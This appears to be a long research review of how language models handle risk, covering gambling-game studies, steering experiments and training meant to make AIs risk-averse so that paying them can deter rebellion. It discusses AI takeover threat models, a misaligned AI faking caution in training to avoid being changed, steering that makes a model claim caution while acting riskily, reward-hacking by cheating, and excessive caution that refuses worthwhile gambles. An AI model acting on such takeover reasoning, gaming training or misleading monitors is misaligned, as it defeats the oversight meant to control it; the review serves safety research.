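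These agents' fitted θ and α were both zero, but a learning rate of zero does not mean they were unable to learn. They never left location 1, so they never saw evidence that could have changed their choices. An evaluator might call their caution stable because it lasted the whole game, but it is unknown whether it would have survived the discovery that location 3 was usually safe. A version with full feedback, showing each round what would have happened at every location, could settle this. Agents that still stayed at location 1 would be showing a preference, while any that moved forward would be showing that their beliefs had held them back.

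#### Adding a partner

After the solo rounds, the agents with personas played 60 more in pairs. Each member of a pair chose a location, and the pair foraged at the midpoint. The more cautious member moved towards its partner by about 0.67 of a location on average, and the bolder one by about 0.36. In pairs of people, the bolder member moved more.

A cautious agent that moves forward might have become bolder, or it might be trying to accommodate its partner. The researchers compared three formulas for each agent. For 53% of agents, the best fit was a formula in which the agent gives weight to its partner's expected choice. For 29%, it was one in which the partner shifts the agent's own θ, and for 18%, one in which the agent ignores its partner and keeps learning from outcomes. So for most agents the shift looked like a change in goals or beliefs. The 29% are the closest these experiments come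 to measuring a change in risk attitude, and the only evidence for that change is that one formula fitted better than two others.

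## Gambling games with a running balance

In the 100-round game by Horowitz and Plonsky, a bad run lowered the model's score but did not change the choice it faced next. In a game with a running balance, a loss also reduces what the player can stake next, takes it further from any target and brings it closer to ruin (having nothing left to bet). The balance or the target alone can therefore change how the player bets.

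A target can make ruin likely even when every bet is fair. Suppose a player with $100 bets until it has either $500 or nothing. Fair bets keep its average balance at $100, so it can reach $500 at most 20% of the time. In general, as *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) explains, the chance of multiplying a balance by r before going bankrupt is at most 1/r. Raising the target from $200 to $500 therefore raises the minimum chance of ruin from 50% to 80%.

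### A slot machine that loses money

The best-known study of this kind is *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* by Lee, Shin and colleagues, which first appeared in September 2025 and was revised for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. They gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet has a 30% chance of winning, and a win pays three times the stake. Each dollar staked therefore returns 0.3 × $3 = 90 cents on average, so a risk-neutral or risk-averse player that knows the odds should not bet at all.

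Every stake was $10 under fixed betting, while under variable betting the model chose any stake from $5 up to its balance. The prompt could include any combination of five additions: the payout, the win rate, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, an instruction to maximise the reward, and an instruction to set a target and follow it (the goal prompt). Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 resulting prompts under each betting rule. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

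| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, variable | Average variable stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
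| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.80 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes. Part of this follows from the rules, because losing $100 in fixed $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the models stopped sooner than that on average. Claude and Llama played long games with moderate bets, while Gemini played fewer rounds than it did with fixed bets, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came from a single large first bet. Those 320 games can't involve loss chasing, which means betting to win back earlier losses, because Gemini hadn't lost anything yet.

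All six are small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. Only a quarter of the prompts stated both the payout and the win rate, so in most games the model could not have calculated that playing the machine loses money on average.

### Measuring a raised bet

Lee and colleagues measured loss chasing by how much a model bets as a share of its balance. After one loss, that share rose by 58% on average under variable betting and by 10% under fixed betting. After one win, it rose by 28% under variable betting.

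The share can rise without the stake rising. A player that loses $10 out of $100 and bets $10 again has gone from staking 10% of its balance to staking 11%, which accounts for the 10% figure under fixed betting. One sample prompt in the paper contains these four losing rounds:

| Balance before the bet | Stake | Share of balance | Counted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $15 | 12.5% | – |
| $105 | $20 | 19.0% | 52% |
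| $85 | $15 | 17.6% | 0% |
| $70 | $15 | 21.4% | 21% |

The stake went up once, went down once and then stayed the same, but the measure counts two rises and no falls. Because it ignores falls, it also counts random variation as a rise. A player that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of its balance would score 25% after both wins and losses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of a falling balance and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. The 58% figure means models risked a larger share of their remaining balance, but not necessarily more dollars.

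### What a fixed utility function allows

A player can raise its stake after every loss without any change in what it wants. Suppose it has $100, knows the slot machine's odds and cares only about finishing with $140. A win adds twice the stake, so it bets $20. If it loses, it has $80 and needs to bet $30. If it loses again, it has $50 and needs to bet $45. This plan gives it about a 66% chance of reaching $140. That is good for this goal, since even with fair bets the chance could not exceed 71%.

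Other fixed utility functions lead to different patterns. A player with logarithmic utility follows the Kelly rule, which Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give as a formula for the share of wealth to stake:

f = (gp − (1 − p)) / g

Here p is the chance of winning and g is the net gain per dollar staked. At the slot machine g is 2 and p is 0.3, so f is −0.05 and the player bets nothing. A player that wrongly believes p is 0.4 calculates f as 0.1 and stakes a tenth of its balance.

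| Player | First stake | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral or risk-averse, knows the odds | $0 | – | – |
| Logarithmic utility, believes it wins 40% of the time | $10.00 | $9.00 | $8.10 |
| CARA with a = 0.01, believes it wins 40% of the time | $9.59 | $9.59 | $9.59 |
| Knows the odds, wants only to reach $140 | $20 | $30 | $45 |

Prospect theory also allows loss chasing if the reference point stays at the starting $100. With the median parameters from 1992, a player rejects a $5 bet at the start. Once the player is $10 down, a $5 bet offers a 30% chance of getting back to $100. Under the theory's formulas, that bet is worth −14.3 and stopping is worth −17.1, so the player bets.

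If a player has a fixed utility function over its final balance, knows the odds, and faces no set final round, its stake should depend only on its current balance. A player with $90 should bet the same amount whether it had $100 and lost $10, or had $70 and won $20 on a $10 stake, unless it is indifferent between several stakes. A researcher could test this by showing a model both histories with the odds stated. If its stakes differed, either the history had changed its beliefs despite the stated odds, or its preferences were not a fixed function of its balance.

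A fixed target also can't explain a player that reaches $140 and then aims for $200. Either its goal changed or reaching $140 was never its whole goal.

### Addiction or something plainer

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour in which a model loses control of its stakes, chases losses and raises its goals during play. They don't claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal. But the term suggests a drive to gamble, so it is worth checking how much of the behaviour simpler explanations can account for.

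#### Following the stated goal

The clearest evidence on the effect of goals comes from a second game, which was not set in a casino. In each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three losing investments with different spreads. The six models went bankrupt in about 19% of games without the goal prompt and about 36% with it. The instruction to maximise the reward made no difference.

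A model that is just following its instructions could produce this result. Once it has set a target above its balance, it can reach that target only by betting. An instruction to maximise the reward gives it no such reason to play a losing game. In one small comparison using the slot machine, the goal prompt reduced how often Gemma stopped, from 64% of decisions to 6%.

The goal prompt also made the models choose the investment with the widest spread of outcomes more often, in 38% to 42% of decisions compared with 26% to 32% without it. This choice can also help a player reach a target. In the version for Llama and Gemma, a $10 stake on the riskiest investment has a 10% chance of an $80 profit, while the same stake on the safest has a 50% chance of an $8 profit. To get from $100 to $180 with $10 stakes, a player needs one win on the riskiest investment but at least ten on the safest.

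Raising the target during play is harder to explain this way. If we count only targets that the models stated outright, they raised the target in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it. But the prompt may have encouraged this. In the slot machine game, the instruction to set a target appears again partway through play, so a model that names a new one is partly following that instruction.

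The goal prompt also changed how the models explained their bets. Lee and colleagues searched the explanations from the slot machine games for phrases such as "recover", "win back" and "recoup". All six models used this loss-chasing language more per game under the goal prompt. But longer games give a model more chances to use such words. When the researchers counted only decisions made after a loss, the increase held in four models.

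Nobody checked the keyword rules against human judgement, and keyword matching can't distinguish an argument for chasing losses from an argument against it. In one of the paper's examples of loss recovery, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses, then warns that doing so could use up its funds.

#### Freedom to bet more

Variable betting allows larger stakes than $10, which could explain the extra bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving both betting rules the same maximum. The model had to stake the maximum every time under fixed betting but could stake any amount up to it under variable betting. With all five additions in the prompt, three models still went bankrupt more often under variable betting, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, depending on the maximum. With none of the additions, two of the three never went bankrupt under either rule.

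Larger stakes are therefore not the main cause. A further test on Llama added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 stake | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| Llama picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| Llama picks a stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
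| Llama picks a stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy rises because the model can choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens. But playing for longer would also produce the results in the table. When Llama could adjust its stake, it bet less per round and played for many more rounds. Anyone who keeps making $31 bets at this machine will eventually go bankrupt, even if they never raise their stakes after losing.

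#### Not acting on the odds

A model may also play because it doesn't know that players lose money on average, or because it doesn't act on that knowledge. Among prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower for those that stated both the payout and the win rate.

A direct instruction had a larger effect. With a $70 maximum and variable bets, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximize expected value. Bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction.

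Most of the models' ruinous play therefore stopped when the prompt stated the conclusion. Llama's 47% is the strongest remaining evidence for something like compulsion, but it may also reflect a small model's poor ability to follow instructions.

#### Imitating gambling text

The slot machine prompt places the model in a casino and includes a count of its consecutive losses, so a model trained on stories about gamblers might imitate them. Lee and colleagues tested for this by adding an example game to the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or raised its stakes. The example had a clear effect in only one of six comparisons using commercial models, raising Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 21% to 52%. An arithmetic error in the examples may have exaggerated that effect.

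This test checks whether the models imitate an example in the prompt, but not whether they follow habits learned from gambling stories in training. The investment game is better evidence about those habits because it has no casino. Letting the models choose their stakes in that game mostly made it last longer, without a sharp rise in bankruptcies. The casino setting may therefore contribute to the slot machine result, although the two games also differ in other ways.

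### Poker and football bets

More capable models have shown fewer signs of desperation. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. In one experiment, most models entered fewer hands when they started with 500 or 100 chips and their opponents had 1,000. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often when it had 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

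The researchers assigned the smaller balances, so this experiment separates the effect of having a small balance from the effect of having just lost. It can't rule out loss chasing, because the models started with no loss to win back. The size of a player's stack also affects which hands are worth playing, so playing fewer hands doesn't measure risk aversion alone.

*KellyBench* tests a longer run of real gains and losses. Five leading models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using bookmakers' odds and data from earlier seasons. Each model played the season five times, and the results are scaled to a starting balance of £100,000. All five lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy and three made a profit.

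Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor predictions and say that poor control of stakes often made the losses worse. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the Kelly rule, but in one run never managed to use it and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. An evaluator who saw only the stake would have mistaken this software failure for extreme risk-taking.

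The two strongest models sometimes made smaller bets after poor results. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the amount the Kelly rule recommends. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and made penny bets for the rest of the season. A lower estimate of its own skill could entirely explain each model's change, even though both changes look like caution.

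### Balloons and cards

Psychologists use two standard games to measure how far people will go for a reward when each step adds risk. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a temporary bank. The player can stop and collect the money at any time, but loses any uncollected money if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst.

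Suppose each pump adds one point, and the chance of bursting is 1 in 8 on the first pump, 1 in 7 on the second and so on. Stopping after four pumps then gives the highest average score, two points. A player who knows these odds and stops after two pumps is risk-averse, but one who doesn't know them may only be overestimating the chance of a burst.

The Columbia Card Task removes much of this ambiguity by stating the odds. The player sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card subtracts a large number and ends the round. In the "hot" version, players turn cards one at a time and see the results, while in the "cold" version they say in advance how many they will turn. If the single loss card subtracts 250 points and each gain card adds 10, a risk-neutral player should turn six cards, and the seventh has an expected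 value of zero.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of language models on the balloon task, now mainly of historical interest. It ran seven psychology experiments on 35 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the balloon task, models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but got the same score. This can happen because a player earns nothing by never pumping or by never stopping. The researchers took the extremes as a sign that the models struggled to understand the risk.

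### Steering what a model says and how it plays

If a model's answers about risk and its play both came from the same attitude, an internal change that affected its answers should also affect its play, and vice versa. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

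They first looked for directions, which are patterns in a model's activations. In the basic method, they recorded activations in two contrasting conditions, such as reading an instruction to take risks and reading one to avoid them, and calculated the average difference. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played a game (the balloon task or the cold version of the card task) or answered a questionnaire (DOSPERT or a Big Five personality test that never mentions risk).

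The nine methods for finding a direction fall into four groups. The table shows each group's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted an effect above 3.5 as clear.

| Source of the direction | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as turning as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
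| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A change in stated attitude usually did not change play. Directions from descriptions of people had a clear effect on questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but had a clear effect on play in none of 40. Directions from the model's own choices affected play rather than questionnaire answers. This does not conflict with Fish and colleagues' finding that survey scores predicted models' advice, because advice, like a survey answer, is something a model says.

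Game instructions affected both, which seemed to make them the exception, but an instruction to turn as many cards as possible could just make a model favour large numbers. After the researchers removed patterns linked to quantities, task wording and answer formats, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

Even the directions that strongly affected play may not represent an attitude to risk. The researchers built them by comparing card layouts where the model would turn many cards with layouts where it would turn few. Those layouts also differ in how dangerous they are, so the directions could partly represent a belief that the current layout is safe. Also, only 7% of their effect carried over from one game to the other.

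Lee and colleagues reduced a similar problem in their slot machine experiment by comparing rounds in which a model's stake was unusually high or low for its balance and the stage of the game. Removing the resulting direction cut Gemma's average stake from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding a different direction, which helped predict how aggressively the models would bet, did not change their stakes. A monitor could therefore detect risky betting from a pattern that does not control it.

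Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a direction that affected play with one that affected questionnaire answers. When both directions pointed towards risk or both away from it, answers and play moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed one of them, answers and play moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

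The games in this study were single decisions made in advance, so the models had no running balance and no losses to chase. The score was also coarse because it compared the probability of turning more than 16 cards with the probability of turning 16 or fewer. In the example above, a direction that moved a model from three cards to eight could take it from risk aversion to risk seeking without changing its score. A test that used the hot version and recorded every card could detect such a change and show whether steering still worked after a loss.

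## Training studies: whether instilled caution carries over

Researchers can also train a model to be cautious and then check whether the caution survives outside the training conditions. This has an advantage over testing existing models, because the researchers know the intended attitude and can measure how far the model departs from it in each new setting. Much of this work follows from one proposal in AI safety.

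### Paying AIs not to rebel

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill consider a future AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might have little to lose by trying to seize power. They suggest paying it, in money or computing power, for as long as it cooperates, so that it has something to lose.

How much humans would have to promise an AI to keep it from rebelling depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing, and that there is only a 51% chance humans would keep their promise. If the AI is risk-neutral, the promised payment has to be worth about 98% of everything it could seize.

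A CARA agent with a = 0.01 per dollar needs far less. Under the formula u(x) = −exp(−ax), having nothing has a utility of −1 and unlimited resources have a utility of 0, so rebellion is worth −0.5 on average. A 51% chance of $394 is worth

0.51 × (−exp(−3.94)) + 0.49 × (−1) ≈ −0.4999

which is slightly better, so the agent cooperates. The $394 is the present value of all future payments. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day.

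More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the payment has to exceed

−ln(1 − q/p) / a

With q at 50%, this is about $81 when p is 90% and $393 when p is 51%. When p is no higher than q, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill therefore don't expect the plan to restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope to use it on earlier, weaker systems, which might accept payment to reveal their misalignment or help with safety research.

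They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) partly because repeating a bet doesn't make a CARA agent less cautious. Someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to win $200 or lose $100 might accept 100 such bets, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300. A CARA agent with a risk aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 refuses both the single bet and the package of 100. Its expected utility for n independent bets is −kⁿ, where k is the average of exp(−ax) over the possible payoffs x of one bet. Here k is about 1.43, so every extra bet makes the package worse. This is useful if an AI, or many copies of it, will face the same choice many times.

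The proposal concerns risk aversion over resources. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the term for training a model to avoid answers that would receive a very low reward.

### Why the attitude has to carry over

The minimum payment is inversely proportional to a. If an AI has a = 0.01 in a test but a = 0.0001 when it notices a real opportunity to rebel, the minimum rises from $393 to about $39,300. Developers can allow for some drift by paying more than the minimum, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers could afford to pay hundreds or thousands of times as much. But no affordable payment would be enough if the AI became risk-neutral.

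Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power. The AI would probably come across one during other work, and it would have to estimate its own chances instead of choosing between two lettered options with stated odds.

That estimate could make the deal fail even if the AI's attitude to risk stayed the same. Suppose an AI has broken minor rules 20 times and nobody has noticed. Its chance of going unnoticed again is 21/22, or about 95%, by Laplace's rule of succession. If the AI applied the same figure to a rebellion, no payment would be enough unless the AI was more than 95% sure of receiving it. So training would have to instil an attitude to risk that holds when the stakes are enormous and the format is unfamiliar, and the AI would also need accurate beliefs about the odds.

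### From small prizes to astronomical ones

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution carries over to larger stakes. The team, which includes Thornley, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on much larger prizes, up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training range.

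In the tests, the "Cooperate" option is a lottery with a good chance of a moderate payoff, while the "Rebel" option has a lower chance of a much larger one. The researchers use these labels but show the model only the lotteries.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose a Cooperate option in about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes. The researchers tried several methods:

- Fine-tuning on worked answers, which show the reasoning of a CARA agent, raised the rate to about 70%. A variant called tie training, which includes questions where the best options are equally good, did equally well.
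- Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the CARA answer over one that maximises expected value, raised it to 52%.
- Activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations, raised it to 39%.

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The results are least settled for steering, which worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama, according to an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

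The rise from 2% to 70% is large, but the researchers say the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, even an AI that cooperated 99% of the time would have a 63% chance of rebelling at least once in 100 opportunities.

It is also unclear what the models learned. The worked answers spell out the CARA calculation, and a model that has learned it can apply it at any stakes, because every very large prize has a utility close to 0. The result may therefore show that a calculation carries over, which would still be useful but might not help when a situation provides no figures. Steering doesn't teach a calculation, so its smaller effect is harder to explain this way.

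The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternative in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising a cautious answer seems much easier than reliably producing one.

### The same training on newer models

Dhoot and colleagues applied three of these methods to four newer models and compared them with their own method, character training. The table shows how often each model chose the Cooperate option at astronomical stakes, based on 200 questions. The last column shows the best of 12 versions of character training, chosen by scores on three sets of questions including this one, so it makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

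| Model | Before training | Worked answers | Tie training | Preference optimisation | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% | 97% |

No method worked well on all four models. Worked answers brought Qwen3-8B to about 70% but the larger Qwen3.8-27B to only 12%. Preference optimisation was the best method for the 27B model but did almost nothing for the two Gemma models. A developer could not assume that a method that worked on one model would work on its successor.

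### A written character

Character training starts with a constitution, here a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements about the model's attitude to risk and resources. One is "I am risk-averse, not timid", followed by a promise to accept small risks that are clearly worthwhile. The constitution also includes the CARA formula with a = 0.01 and an instruction to write out the full calculation before choosing between gambles.

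The training works by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt. The student, which doesn't see the constitution, writes answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. The training then adjusts it to assign each word a probability closer to the teacher's. Dhoot and colleagues excluded menus of gambles with numerical odds from the training material, so the format of the main test was new to the students.

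The researchers also trained each model on three control constitutions. One described the keeper of a small-town mineral collection and did not mention risk. Training on it raised Gemma-4-12B's rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 4% to only 12%, while the best risk-averse constitution raised it to 87%, so most of that constitution's effect came from its content about risk.

The wording of the constitution mattered too. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", were more effective than instructions for particular situations, and including worked examples usually made the result worse. The 12 constitutions all described the same degree of risk aversion, but Gemma-4-31B's rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes ranged from 38% to 97% depending on the constitution. Caution can therefore depend on the wording of the training material as well as the wording of the test.

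The caution carried over unevenly to other goods. In the best version of Gemma-4-31B, the rate of CARA choices rose from 23% to 81% for gambles over computing time, but only from 21% to 26% for a user's money, and it did not change for lives saved. Under the constitution, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow a user's preferences about the user's money, so this narrow effect may be the correct behavior. The effect was less narrow in the best version of Gemma-4-12B, where the rate for a user's money rose from 23% to 57%.

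### The same choice in other formats

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned to answer menus by changing the format in four ways. They placed the choice inside a larger task, had the model commit to its choice through a tool call, replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", or asked what share of a budget to put into a gamble. A fifth set tested for excessive caution with favourable gambles that a CARA agent with a = 0.01 should accept but one with a = 0.1 should refuse.

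The table shows how often the best character-trained version of each model made the choice that matches a = 0.01. The "other methods" are the three from the previous table, which train directly on menus.

| Model | Inside other work | Tool call | Odds in words | Budget share | Average of these four | Average for other methods | Favourable gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 97% | 100% | 75% | 90% | 52–57% | 97% |
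| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 100% | 97% | 86% | 95% | 46–50% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 67% | 90% | 95% | 56% | 77% | 46–85% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 51–83% | 0% |

The Qwen results are the best evidence so far that training can instil caution that survives a change of format. Both models also accepted nearly all the favourable gambles, so they were not always choosing the safest option. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because the researchers picked the best of its 12 versions but ran each of the other methods only once. However, they picked that version by its scores on the menus, before testing any of the new formats.

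Caution learned from menus can fail badly on the open budget questions. For a = 0.01, the right share of the budget to gamble was typically about 13%. After training on worked answers, Qwen3.5-9B chose more cautiously from menus, but on the budget questions it typically gambled everything, as a risk-neutral agent would. Its typical reply was only nine tokens (words or parts of words) long. The character-trained version typically gambled 16%, after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

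Oddly, the two character-trained Qwen models did worse on the menus than on the new formats. Averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes, they made the CARA choice on the menus only 54% and 39% of the time. This is possibly because the menus, unlike the new formats, came with an instruction to think briefly and return only a label. The models may have needed more space to do the calculation their constitution required. But the questions also differed, and the teachers scored about 85% on the menus under the same instruction. Testing the Qwen models on the same questions with and without the instruction would show whether it lowered their scores.

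Character training helped the Gemma models less. On average, the two methods based on worked answers outperformed it on Gemma-4-12B, and tie training outperformed it on Gemma-4-31B.

All five formats tell the model how likely each outcome is, one of them in words, so the model never has to learn the odds from outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill suggest varying whether the AI receives the probabilities or has to estimate them, along with its starting wealth and the background story. A simple test would give a trained model a list of past payoffs, or let it play 100 rounds under partial feedback, and then ask it to estimate the odds before a final choice. If the model misjudged the odds, it would get the wrong answer however well it had learned the CARA formula.

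### Too much caution and other side effects

Gemma-4-31B had perfect scores in three formats, but it put nothing into the gamble in the budget questions and refused every favourable gamble. A model that always chose the safest option would get the same scores. Dhoot and colleagues report that it answered without calculating, and its typical reply to the budget questions was two tokens long.

The model's caution also varied with the format. On menus designed to detect excessive caution, it avoided the overly cautious option 62% of the time, down from 82% before training. No single value of a describes a model that accepts many worthwhile risks on a menu but none when it must make a tool call. An evaluator who ran only the first three formats would have concluded that the training had completely succeeded.

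Character training also changed preferences that it was not meant to affect. On average, all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78% with the risk-averse constitutions. The mineral collector's constitution raised it to 53%, so part of the change in that model may come from character training in general. In Gemma-4-31B, the risk-averse constitutions raised the rate from 7% to between 12% and 52%, but the mineral collector's did not raise it.

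Thornley and MacAskill propose delaying some payments to an AI until humans can judge the quality of its work, so impatience could make deals with the AI more expensive. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, a $393 payment has to rise to $633 if it is delayed five years. At 30% a year, it has to rise to about $1,460, which is still affordable. An impatient AI would also behave differently in a long task, which an observer could mistake for a change in its attitude to risk.

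Power-seeking and general ability changed little. The models' agreement with risk-averse statements did not always match their choices. Gemma-4-31B's agreement rose from 51% to 99% after the best character training, but only to 53% after tie training. Yet both methods made it choose the safe lottery in most cases at astronomical stakes. Qwen3.5-9B's agreement stayed at about 72% while its caution in the new formats rose sharply. As in the steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, a questionnaire could miss a large change in behaviour.

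### Caution from ordinary training

Models may also become cautious without anyone intending it. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher score on ethics tests was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. The added caution persisted despite prompts meant to counter it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such training could discourage worthwhile risks.

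This kind of caution would not be enough for the deals that Thornley and MacAskill have in mind. Dhoot and colleagues' four starting models had already been trained as chat assistants, but three of them chose the safe lottery at astronomical stakes no more than 6% of the time. Training a model to avoid harm may make it wary of a risky investment without making extra resources less valuable to it. Other influences also work against this caution, since the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were closer to risk neutrality on modest gambles than their predecessors.

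*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares ways of deliberately changing a model's risk preferences. Prompts shifted the preferences in the intended direction, examples in the context had unstable effects, and further training worked best. This is consistent with the case for training, but the results from Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a detailed prompt can also be effective. When the prompt contained the best constitution for each model, the models made CARA choices on the menus 85% to 88% of the time. However, a prompt stops working once it is removed.

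### Whether later training would preserve the caution

A leading model goes through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which any caution instilled early would have to survive. Even if the caution were instilled at the end, it would have to survive any later update. Dhoot and colleagues tested their models straight after character training, so their results don't show how long the effect would last.

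Instilled caution may not carry over. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a useful but rarely tried action even rarer in a puzzle game. Thornley and MacAskill warn that developers might accidentally reward an AI for cheating on its tasks. Cheating and risk aversion are compatible in principle, but training on one narrow behaviour can have broad and unexpected effects, so they recommend testing whether training an AI to cheat makes it less risk-averse.

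They are encouraged by how quickly models can learn to be cautious. In one earlier experiment, GPT-4o learned to choose cautiously between gambles after a single pass through 32 examples. But a trait instilled this easily might also be easy to remove. How quickly a model learns also depends on the training method. During character training, the two Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then changed sharply.

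Their most ambitious suggestion is to make later training reinforce the caution. Developers would pay the AI during reinforcement learning, with payments set so that the AI's expected utility under the CARA formula rises in step with its expected reward. For example, they could pay

−100 ln(1 − 0.98R) dollars

for a reward R between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 then pays $391, and a reward of 0.55 pays $77. Suppose the AI can either earn 0.55 for certain or take an even chance of 1 or 0. An AI that wanted the most money on average would take the gamble, which pays about $196 on average. But the gamble has an expected reward of only 0.5, so training would push the AI towards the sure option, as the CARA formula requires.

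This could keep up the pressure towards risk aversion throughout training if the AI cares about the payments. It might not produce accurate beliefs about rare events, which the AI might seldom encounter during training. To find out whether caution lasts, researchers could measure a model's certainty equivalents in several formats, train it further on ordinary coding tasks, and repeat the measurements.

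### Objections to the proposal

In online discussion of the proposal, one critic doubted that risk aversion would carry over to a real opportunity for takeover if the AI was already badly misaligned. Such an AI might understand that it was in training and choose the cautious option only to avoid being changed. Its safe choices would then not be evidence of what it would do once it had a good chance of taking over.

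Thornley replied that he was not confident either, and that it is hard to be confident about any safety property in those conditions. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that the chances are still good enough to justify trying. The CARA formula is simple, so a model might learn it before it can deceive its trainers. The target is also broad, because an AI could have almost any goal as long as it valued each extra unit of resources less than the last. The experiments so far give some evidence that caution can carry over from small stakes to large ones, but they used models that had no known reason to fake caution, so they do not address the critic's main point.

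The same critic worried that risk aversion might make a misaligned AI cautious about everything, including deals. Such an AI would never rebel, but it would also never reveal its misalignment, and it might wait instead. Thornley answered that a promise of, say, $1,000 with few conditions should easily tempt a risk-averse AI.

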